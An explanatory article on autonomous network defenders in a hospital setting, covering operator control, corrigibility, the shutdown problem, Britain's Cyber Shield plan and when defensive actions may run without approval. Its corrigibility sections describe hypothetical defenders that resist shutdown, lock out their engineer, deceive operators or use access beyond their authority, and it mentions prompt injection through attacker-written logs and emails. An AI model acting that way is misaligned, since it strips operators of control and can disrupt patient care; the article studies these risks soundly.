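# Autonomous security systems: making them capable enough to stop attacks while operators keep control

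## What is the conflict between capability and control in a security system?

An autonomous security system is software that monitors a computer network and can act on it by itself, for example by disconnecting an infected computer. The software is a *defender*, and its *operator* is the person or team with the right to direct, correct and stop it. The field is called autonomous cyber defence, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of it. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and Georgetown University in the United States, describes agents that would take over some of the tasks of human security staff "at the speed of digital attacks".

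Speed is much of the reason for having an autonomous defender, and the defender loses that speed if a person must approve every step. But without that approval, it can stop a service that people need, or wipe a computer that no attacker touched, before anyone can object. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) write that designers who limit an agent's autonomy reduce the harm it can do but may also leave it unable to do its job.

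Making a security system more capable increases two risks. Wider access and faster reactions let it stop more attacks, but they also increase the damage from its errors. The ability to plan helps it anticipate intruders, but might also help it evade its operators' control. These problems need different remedies, though discussions of "losing control" often treat them as one.

### From alarm to action

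Network defence runs in a cycle. A program or an analyst detects signs of a possible attack in data from sensors and logs. A person or program then decides whether it is an attack and which response is worthwhile, and acts. The effects of that action show up in the data for the next round. Detection is the most automated step. When Lohn and colleagues reviewed research on reinforcement learning (a method by which software learns from trial and reward) in security, they found five times as many applications to detection as to response. A typical tool raises an alarm and leaves people to decide what to do and carry it out.

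Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), suffered badly in 2021 because it did not act on an early warning of an attack. In mid-March, an HSE user opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. On 31 March, antivirus software on that workstation detected two tools often used by groups that spread ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them, The Irish Times reported from the official review by the consultancy PwC (2021). The software did not block the malicious commands because the HSE was running it in monitor mode, according to the law firm BLG (2022), and the HSE identified no incident up to 6 May. The attackers set off the ransomware on 14 May. One independent hospital and the Department of Health had followed up alerts they saw in the preceding week, and they blocked the ransomware with measures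 that included forced password resets.

The HSE contained the attack late and drastically, by switching off all its IT systems and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. PwC found that this ended the attackers' access but also immediately cut health staff off from every system the HSE provided, including patient records. Full recovery took four months, according to HHS, the US health department.

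In the Irish case, nobody's duty to act was tied to the alarm. The case does not show a need for machine speed, since six weeks is ample time for a person to read an alert. A tool in blocking mode would have acted on the alarm without waiting for a person, though nobody can know whether it would have kept these attackers out for good. The case also shows that defensive action in a hospital can harm patients, so telling the defender to act whenever in doubt does not resolve the conflict.

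### A defender on a hospital network

Suppose a hospital installs a defender that can isolate a computer from the network, suspend a user's account, and change the firewall rules that determine which parts of the network may exchange traffic. Its operator is the hospital's security team, which has one engineer on call at night.

Each power that can stop an attack can also disrupt the hospital's work. Isolating a machine keeps ransomware from spreading out of it, but also keeps the nurse using it from seeing test results. Suspending an account locks out the doctor who owns it as well as the thief who stole the password. A firewall rule can separate the laboratory from an infected office, but it can also cut the laboratory off from the wards. During a real attack, this disruption may well be justified. With a *false positive*, meaning harmless activity that the defender treats as an attack,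 it brings no benefit.

A defender's *autonomy* is the range of actions it takes without a person approving each one. Its *authority* is what the operator has permitted it to do, which can differ from what its accounts and permissions technically allow. For example, the team may have authorised it to isolate only office computers, while its administrator account would let it isolate any machine in the building, including those in intensive care.

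The operator's role is usually described by its relation to the "loop" of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the defender proposes to suspend an account and the engineer approves or refuses. With a human *on the loop*, the defender suspends the account while the engineer watches and can reverse the decision. With a human *out of the loop*, the defender acts and nobody can intervene, although somebody may read the log later.

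These labels fit single actions better than whole systems. Kott and colleagues sketch a scheme that combines all of them, for military agents that may have poor contact with their operators. At the lowest level, the agent carries out reflexes without asking, and the operator cannot override them. At the next level are prepared routines, where the operator knows the agent's default in advance and can override it if communications allow. Other decisions have to wait for outside information, and the agent hands some tasks over entirely to a person or another agent. Lohn and colleagues point out that human defenders, too, rarely have full freedom to act without approval.

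### How a defender gets beyond its operator

An autonomous defender can act faster than its operator can follow, use its access to do things the operator has not authorized, or reason about the operator and work around them.

The worry that machines may act too fast for people to control them is older than computer networks. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common belief that people can always intervene in a machine they made. Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who had named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. He granted that people might eventually understand anything their machines did, but that understanding could come long after the machine had finished, too late for criticism to matter.

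Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because the operator also needs to know that it should be stopped. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he has lost the sense of his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, because he learned six months too late that he should have halted production. Even a slow process like this can do damage before its supervisor finds out, because the two work on different time scales. On that reading, the Irish antivirus alarm is an example of the same problem, even though no machine there acted too fast for people to keep up.

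In the hospital, a defender might mistake a routine software update for an attack and isolate every computer that installs it while the on-call engineer is still logging in. The defender would obey the engineer's order to stop, but the order would come too late to prevent the disruption. Kott and colleagues describe a similar problem involving several machines. Suppose that each gateway on a network learns to slow down when one source suddenly sends more traffic. In an emergency, all the gateways may do this at once, slowing the network when people need it most, even though each gateway followed a sensible rule.

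A defender has excess access when it can affect more than its task requires. Lohn and colleagues imagine an agent with the goal of keeping malware off all systems, which it achieves by turning them all off. If its permissions allow it to do this in a hospital, the operator's unstated wish to keep treating patients won't stop it. Kott and colleagues analyse such risks by *impact*, the harm an agent might do without anyone intending it, and *reach*, how far that harm can extend. They hold that reach should not exceed what the task needs. For an agent on a network, reach may include every connected device. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that spread beyond the particular system its makers had targeted. An operator can reduce excess access by narrowing a defender's permissions, but a defender with no power over the machines in intensive care cannot isolate one of them during an attack.

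A system that acts quickly and has more access than it needs can do damage without any strategic intent. For example, a short script with a bad rule and an administrator's password could take the hospital offline in seconds.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts two agents to show what more a system needs to work around its operator. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows it can be shut down, has a goal, and can disable its own off-switch, whether it shuts down also depends on what the agent wants. "Knows" and "wants" can be shorthand here, because the argument requires only an agent that acts as if it had such knowledge and such a goal.

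Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) draw the line in much the same place in *Corrigibility*. They write that programmers can easily make a simple agent stop at the press of a button, and that difficulties begin only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people at the button. A system's behavior may not show which side of the line it is on. If the hospital's defender suspends the on-call engineer's account, it may have misidentified who was logging in, or it may have acted because the engineer was about to halt it. The engineer loses control either way. Better detection would prevent the mistake, but it would not stop a defender that locks out the engineer to avoid being halted.

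Wiener had the same worry, with less evidence. He compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. He argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. His evidence from machines was that checkers programs could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. That is good evidence that a machine can exceed its designer's skill, but it doesn't show whether the machine will obey. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, but regretted his later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

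### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* is the quality that would make a capable agent safe to correct. Soares and colleagues introduced the notion for an agent that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
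3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

Suppose the on-call engineer withdraws the hospital defender's power to suspend accounts. A corrigible defender gives up that power, and so do any helper programs it has placed on other computers. If the team's command console loses its connection, the defender restores the link or reports the fault. The ban on deception matters as much as the off-switch, because a defender could halt whenever told to and still be incorrigible if it had hidden errors that would have led the team to stop it sooner. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its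 creators but lacks the ability, so they look for designs in which that incentive never arises.

The *shutdown problem* is narrower. Soares and colleagues took it up as corrigibility in miniature, since switching a system off is the crudest correction there is. In Thornley's formulation it is the problem of designing agents that:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
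3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

A security system has to be competent as well as controllable, because a defender that never does anything is easy to stop but worthless. Thornley fears that developers who cannot make an agent both useful and "shutdownable" may settle for useful. Thornley also proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Soares and colleagues describe how an agent might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press the button, if it stands to gain more from being off than from working. In the hospital, such a defender might isolate ward after ward until the team switches it off, leaving the network unguarded.

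The button need not be physical. Soares and colleagues treat it as a small formal model of correction in general, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces it with a shutdown request of any kind. The broader notion is more practical for a defender, so a *stop order* here means any instruction to halt, pause or shut down, including a typed command. Thorstad also drops the requirement that agents avoid causing such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. This argument has some merit, since a defender that reports a fault in its own detection and recommends a pause is doing what its operator would want. The hospital objects to a defender that manufactures the reason for a pause.

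Thorstad doubts that the problem is as grave as much of the literature suggests. He argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown rests on assumptions that still need support, and that proposed solutions carry a high *safety tax*, the performance a system loses by being made safer. He criticizes the claim that artificial intelligence threatens human extinction or something comparable, and much of his criticism depends on stakes of that size. But a system defending a hospital would also lose performance to these solutions, and would fail to stop some attacks as a result.

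## Why do defenders want systems that act without asking?

Defenders want autonomy mainly because attackers have become faster. If an attack can do its damage before a person can read an alarm and approve a response, a defender that waits for approval loses even when the person decides correctly. "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy," Dan Jarvis told a British conference in April 2026 (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*).

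This argument applies to only some attacks. Let *a* be the time between the defender noticing an attack and the attack doing serious harm, *h* the time the operator takes to decide on a response, and *r* the time the response takes to work.

- If *h* + *r* < *a*, the defender can afford to ask.
- If *r* < *a* ≤ *h* + *r*, the response works only if the defender acts alone.
- If *a* ≤ *r*, even an autonomous defender is too slow.

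Suppose ransomware on one of a hospital's office computers needs 30 minutes to reach the patient records, and isolating the computer takes one minute. An engineer who approves the isolation within 10 minutes can save the records, but one who has to wake up and log in, and answers after 45 minutes, is too late. In the Irish case, the attack took about six weeks, so people could have approved every defensive step.

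Defenders also want systems that act without asking because there can be too many requests for people to review. An engineer who needs two minutes to judge a request can handle 30 an hour. If the system sends 100 an hour, the queue grows by 70 every hour, even if none of the attacks is especially fast and the engineer never loses concentration.

### How fast attacks run

The boldest claims about speed concern the first stage of an attack, finding a weakness. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in July 2026 that AI had cut activities such as reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. Jarvis's example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that in testing found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating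 systems, including some that experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades.

Attackers have to use a flaw before its owner repairs it. They already needed only days to develop an attack from a newly discovered flaw, and AI could cut this to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, which drew on an NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027. A hospital that tests every software update for a week before installing it would be too late in either case. But an engineer can approve an update within hours, so this evidence supports faster repairs more than repairs without approval. It supports autonomy when there are too many repairs for people to approve. The NCSC expects a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers flaws faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI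 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

Much of the evidence on attacks against whole networks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a program can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network. It has since built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers deliberately built in no route for an attacker to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but two of the company's later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time they finished a run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC responded on 1 December with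 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

AISI had switched off the tested model's safeguards against misuse, and the range was not a perfect copy of a working company network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. This matters because a success rate shows that a model can get through a network, but the case for an autonomous defender depends on how long the model takes between its first detectable step and the damage.

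*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ARTEMIS, a system of up to eight coordinated AI agents (programs built around a language model that plan steps and use software tools). On a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, ARTEMIS came second overall at finding ways in, ahead of nine of the ten human professionals. It cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. At that price, an attacker can afford to try many more targets.

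Criminals seem to be using systems that act without asking. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to conventional security tools so that it can plan an attack, examine the results and adapt. The Brazilian newspaper O Liberal explains that these programs were meant for testing an organisation's defences with its consent, and that attackers pair them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Some of the attacks took services offline or compromised systems. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and the tools gave attackers no powers that ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

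A China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike reported in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. That is about 18 organisations a day. AI's role is less certain in the attack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but IBTimes UK cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding.

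The count of serious incidents does not yet show the same acceleration. Jarvis said in April that the NCSC had handled over 200 "nationally significant" incidents in the previous year, more than double the year before. ITPro gives 80 for the year to the end of August 2026. The two counts may not be comparable, and the second period ended just before the rise that the NCSC describes. In July, the NCSC had "not yet seen" attacks in which AI ran every stage of a real intrusion by itself, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). So far, the record supports the argument about attack volume better than the one about split-second attacks, though the AISI results suggest that this could change quickly.

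### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government has concluded that its defences need agents too. In April Jarvis called for national defences that find and address flaws by themselves, "at a speed and scale no human can match". In May the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for such a system, and on 7 July the NCSC published the plan under the name Cyber Shield.

The plan pairs two kinds of agent. "Red" agents probe a network for weaknesses, as an attacker would, and "blue" agents defend it in real time. In the hospital, a red agent might discover that an old server in the laboratory accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, and a blue agent would close that access or watch the server for intruders. The NCSC lists six functions that the whole system needs, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as follows:

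1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough for organisations to use with confidence on working systems, and at scale.
2. Federated agents, which carry out national operations and communicate securely, while each stays under the control of its own organisation.
3. Agents that discover and mitigate vulnerabilities by themselves, "beyond human scale".
4. Agents that use information shared between organisations in real time to detect and contain intruders.
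5. Automated scanning of critical British internet addresses for exposed vulnerabilities.
6. Automated workflows for rapid national countermeasures, such as blocking internet domains known to be malicious.

Scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, The Record reports. The NCSC acknowledges that some of the functions need significant progress in research. The functions still missing are roughly those that could harm the operator. A scanner only looks at a network, so its errors waste staff time on flaws that don't exist. A program that repairs software or contains an intruder changes the network and can break it. The NCSC plans to start with agents that identify vulnerabilities and add automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

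The agents are to work under the control of the organisations that own them. This addresses one worry about a national system, that a government agent might disconnect a hospital's machines over the hospital's objections. It also limits the system's speed. Suppose an intruder breaks into a company that maintains the hospital's scanners, and the company's agent warns the hospital's agent within seconds. If the hospital requires an engineer to approve any action on an outside warning, the fast warning saves little time. Owners can decide how much autonomy a blue agent has, but they still have to choose between speed and approval.

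Most of the work up to December 2026 was preparatory. In May, GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026), but the NCSC gave no timeline in its July plan. It invited companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help, and intends to test with defenders in government and critical sectors before trying anything commercial. In October the NCSC (2026) added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on. That autumn, the *Cyber Shield* chapter of its annual review (2026) still described a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

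### What AI has achieved in defence so far

In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC name three ways AI could help defenders: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Researchers have tested these unevenly. Among the papers on AI agents that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 27 deal with detection, 19 with repairing flaws and only 6 with responding to an attack in progress. Lohn and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in older work on reinforcement learning.

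Agents do fairly well when a person gives them a problem to work on. CORTEX splits the work of sorting alarms among several agents that analyse behaviour, gather evidence and reason about it, and it produces fewer false alarms than a single agent does. CyberSleuth reconstructs attacks from raw network traffic and logs. It identified the exact vulnerability in most of the incidents it examined, and industry experts rated its reports complete and useful.

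Models do much worse when they have to notice the attack themselves. In one benchmark that Shahriar and colleagues describe, a model received raw Windows logs and had to find the times of malicious events without hints. The leading models at the time failed badly. Repairs are also less reliable than they first appear, because a patch can pass a shallow check but leave the flaw open, or fix the flaw but break the program. On a large set of real vulnerabilities, even the best repair agents rarely produced patches that passed both security and functionality tests. A study of working security operations centres, where analysts handle an organisation's alarms, found that language models mostly assist people and seldom make the decisions.

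These results are weak evidence for trusting a system to act alone at night. Reacting within a second doesn't help if the defender picks the wrong machine. Some of the results may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's range. But models may not improve at defence as quickly as they do at attack. In a test of malware analysis and threat intelligence, giving models more computation when answering helped less than it does in coding or mathematics. A model attacking a range can also learn immediately whether a step worked, while a model reading logs gets no signal when it misses an intruder.

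### How much authority attackers and defenders give their agents

Shahriar and colleagues also compared how far research systems may act without approval, sorting 47 offensive and 35 defensive ones into four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes recommendations only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator as a "copilot" | 3 | 15 |
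| 2 | Carries out parts of a task alone, but needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |
| Total | | 47 | 35 |

They conclude that 100% of the offensive systems and 85.7% of the defensive ones have some authority to execute actions. These figures make the two sides look more alike than they are, because they include Level 1 systems, which only assist a person. The shares at Levels 2 and 3 combined are 94% for offence and 43% for defence, and at Level 3 alone they are 83% and 14%. Systems below Level 3 keep some form of human approval, and they make up 17.0% of the offensive systems and 85.7% of the defensive ones.

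The comparison measures how much authority designers intended their systems to have, not how capable the systems are or what companies have installed. The same language model can run a Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent. The systems come from research papers, and many of the offensive ones run in sandboxes where a mistake does little harm. Even a Level 3 defender may have little power over a network. One of the five handles threat intelligence, the analysis of information about attackers, which affects a network far less directly than disconnecting a hospital ward would.

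The figures therefore show that researchers treat errors on the two sides differently, not that criminals' agents are ahead of defenders' agents in the field. An attacker who crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next one, while a hospital suffers the consequences of whatever its defender breaks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) rests on the same asymmetry. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in medical and public-sector systems the wrong defensive action can disrupt as much as the attack. Shahriar and colleagues likewise attribute the defenders' caution to a deliberate trade-off "rather than a capability gap". That seems only partly right, because models did poorly at finding intruders unaided, and designers have good reason to withhold authority from a system that often misses attacks.

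### Would faster defenders solve the wrong problem?

Many successful attacks exploit ordinary failings, such as a weak password or an update that nobody installed. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, objected on these grounds when the NCSC announced Cyber Shield. He told SecurityWeek that organisations that suffer breaches today are mostly "failing to get the basics right", and that many of their problems are failures of process or configuration that an AI agent would not flag. On this view, organisations would benefit more from spending the money on knowing what equipment they own, controlling who can log in, and installing updates.

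The NCSC's own findings give this some support. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections" for gaps that AI has merely exposed, ITPro reports. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. But this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records how attackers got in, not how many of them a basic precaution would have stopped. The owner of a public-facing application may have neglected a flaw for years, or nobody may have known about it until the day of the attack. And once an attacker has logged in with a valid password, the victim may still need a fast response.

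SecurityWeek answers the objection by saying that existing problems have solutions, even if organisations have not fully applied them, while Cyber Shield is for future attacks that have none. This does little to help an organisation that has not applied those solutions. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio argues that agents will be only as good as the identity systems, data and governance they rely on, and may amplify existing weaknesses if those are poor. For instance, a hospital with no reliable list of its machines cannot tell a defender which ones keep patients alive.

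A better reply is that faster attacks make neglect riskier. An unpatched server might once have gone unnoticed for months, but an attacker who can search thousands of networks with little effort is likely to find it sooner. Basic security work therefore becomes more urgent, and agents may be able to do some of it, such as finding forgotten servers or drafting repairs. Good basic security may also not be enough. Two models got through Zero Energy, which had stronger controls and no planted weakness, though it was only a simulation. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

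His advice after that result covers both sides of the dispute: organisations should remove unnecessary internet access and fix flaws within hours, but also detect intruders quickly and be able to isolate infected systems while critical services keep running. Most of the preventive work happens before an attack, when the hospital's engineers can approve changes during the working day. It is easier to justify letting the defender act alone against an intruder who gets past those measures at three in the morning and moves faster than the engineer can respond.

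## Which actions should a defender take without approval?

A hospital that lets its defender act without approval at night has to accept that the defender will sometimes make mistakes. Some of them do little harm. A nurse whose laptop is disconnected can borrow another one, but if the defender disconnects the patient records system, doctors on every ward lose access at once. The hospital therefore has to decide separately for each action whether to require approval, based on how often the defender's alarms are false, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how much damage an attacker does while the defender waits for approval.

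### How an obedient defender can do harm

A defender can follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm, most often through false positives. These are hard to avoid because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a defender examines 100,000 events, of which 100 belong to an attack, and raises an alarm for 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are genuine even though it judges 99% of events correctly.

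When British government teams tried advanced models in their own cyber defence, the models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, according to the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*. The teams kept false positives under control by giving each model a narrow task within a structured process. They were looking for vulnerabilities, so a false finding wasted only staff time, whereas mistakenly isolating a system can also disrupt the work that depends on it.

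Security software can also do great damage without misclassifying anything. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its security software for Windows. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can observe and block almost anything, but a fault can crash the whole machine. The update required Falcon to check 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they started and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

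The CrowdStrike outage shows how much harm deep access can do when one error reaches every machine at once, and that stopping the cause may not undo the effect. It is poor evidence about the judgement of autonomous systems, because no attacker was involved and Falcon had not decided to disconnect anyone. CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines first. A hospital can likewise try a new defensive rule on five laptops before applying it to 500.

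Attackers can also mislead a defender that works as designed. Defenders that learn from data look for patterns, which an attacker can avoid or imitate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that engineers often make a system harder to deceive by preventing it from using some of the patterns that help it make predictions, which makes it worse at recognising new malware.

An attacker can benefit from being noticed when a defender has the authority to act. Someone who wants to disrupt a hospital but cannot break into its records system might make that system look infected so that the defender disconnects it. This works better the more readily the defender reacts. CSET recommends limits on critical security settings to reduce the damage a deceived system can do. It also recommends safeguards that do not rely on machine learning. For instance, the hospital could require a second,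 unrelated sign of infection before anything disconnects the records system.

Building a defender on a language model gives attackers another way to compromise it. The model reads emails, log entries and file names, some of which outsiders wrote, and it may mistake a sentence in one of them for an instruction from its operator. Most software can reduce this risk by avoiding untrusted text, but a defender has to examine the material that attackers produce.

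### When is it worth acting at once?

An invented example shows how the costs of waiting and of mistakes combine. Suppose that waiting for the engineer's approval lets each real attack do an extra £25,000 of damage. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs £4,000, and wrongly isolating the records system costs £1,000,000. Suppose also that the engineer approves every response to a real attack and refuses every response to a false alarm.

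Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *W* the harm from waiting during a real attack, and *C* the harm from acting on a false alarm.

- If the defender acts at once, it makes a costly mistake only when the alarm is false. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
- If it waits, the delay costs something only when the alarm is genuine. The expected cost is *p* × *W*.

The disruption from isolating a machine that really is infected does not affect the comparison, because the engineer would order the same isolation later. Acting at once is cheaper when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

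*p* > *C* / (*C* + *W*).

For the laptop, the threshold is 4,000 / 29,000, or about 14%, so isolating laptops is worthwhile even with six false alarms for every genuine one. For the records system, it is 1,000,000 / 1,025,000, or about 98%, so isolation is worthwhile only if there are at least 40 genuine alarms for every false one.

If 20 of 100 laptop alarms are genuine, acting on all of them immediately costs £320,000 for the 80 false alarms (80 × £4,000), while waiting costs £500,000 for the 20 genuine ones (20 × £25,000). Acting immediately therefore saves £180,000. The same 80 mistakes on the records system would cost £1 million each, or £80 million in total.

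The defender whose alarms were genuine 9% of the time meets neither threshold, so on these figures it should ask for approval before isolating even a laptop. To meet the threshold for the records system while still catching 99% of malicious events, it could raise false alarms on at most about one in 40,000 harmless events.

Some evidence of an attack is much more reliable than other evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to put "honeytokens or tripwires" where no legitimate user would go. A hospital could create a false administrator account that no employee has reason to use. An attempt to log in to that account is far more likely to be malicious than an unusual burst of traffic, so the defender could respond at once. But an attacker who recognises the trap can set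 it off on purpose, so the response should be one the hospital can tolerate.

Engineers make mistakes, so assuming a perfect reviewer makes asking for approval look better than it is. Suppose the engineer wrongly refuses to act in 5% of real attacks, adding £2,000,000 of damage each time, and wrongly approves isolation for 10% of false alarms. The average cost of asking about a real attack then rises from £25,000 to £125,000. The threshold for the laptop falls from 14% to about 3%, and the threshold for the records system falls from 98% to about 88%.

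It is also hard to verify that a defender meets a high threshold. A defender might report that it is 99% certain of an attack on the records, but the hospital needs evidence that this figure is accurate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one such alarm in 41 is false, the team would have to see about 120 of them in a row without a false one. No hospital will survive that many attacks on its records. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but a defender may be less reliable on the hospital's real network than in a simulation.

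Instead of acting fully or waiting, the defender may be able to make the records system read-only for ten minutes while it calls the engineer. Doctors could still look up a patient's allergies, but neither they nor the ransomware could change any records. If this prevents £20,000 of damage in a real attack and costs £5,000 after a false alarm, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real attack is above 20%. The hospital gains more from finding limited actions like this than from debating whether its defender has reached 98%.

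### The NCSC's case for caution

The calculation leaves out who has to answer for a mistake. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks such organisational constraints limit defenders more than technique does. He opened his September 2026 NCSC post with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems".

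*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report on the post, explains that Chismon wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it because defensive success is hard to measure and mistakes damage live systems. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't complain to an attacker.

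Security teams already do much of this weighing in advance. Chismon notes in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that they test applications before release and report any vulnerabilities to the developers. Before a new monitoring centre can start work, its organisation has to settle legal questions and policies, and export data from live systems.

The difficulty is technical as well as political. If a defender isolates a laptop and no attack follows, the isolation may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Changing who approves the action would not provide the evidence to tell which, and without that evidence it is harder to train a better defender.

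Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is too generous to attackers. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, he points out that an attacker's agent can scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest. An engineer whose defender breaks the VPN, the connection that staff use to work remotely, may face discipline or a lawsuit, but usually not an arrest warrant. The risk of arrest constrains criminals whom the police can reach, but it matters less to a group that a hostile government protects.

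The NCSC offers a method for judging which defensive actions organisations can automate. It rates an action's risk by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In the hospital, the team might ask how many machines a new firewall rule affects, how badly it could disrupt them, whether patients depend on them, how predictable the result is, and how quickly an engineer could undo it. Kott and colleagues had already proposed judging agents by impact and reach. The other three criteria help to distinguish actions that would be rated alike on impact and reach, such as disconnecting 20 office computers and disconnecting 20 infusion pumps.

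In the lowest-risk tasks, an agent often advises a person without changing any systems, and Chismon suggests starting with summaries of threat intelligence for human analysts. In its May 2026 guidance, the NCSC likewise expected agents to help most with tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither gives the hospital the protection it wanted from autonomy. A summary does not stop ransomware while the engineer is asleep, and an intruder who has just got past the hospital's other defences may not be well understood.

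A rating of low-risk can be wrong, so Chismon calls for research into how to prove deterministically that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk. Unlike a model's estimate, which holds only in most cases, such a proof would have to hold in every case. In two examples reported by ITPro, he asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to it, and whether AI could take a program apart and show exactly which network calls it could ever make. If the hospital knew that its scanner could contact only two servers, the defender could block the scanner's other connections at any hour without interrupting a scan.

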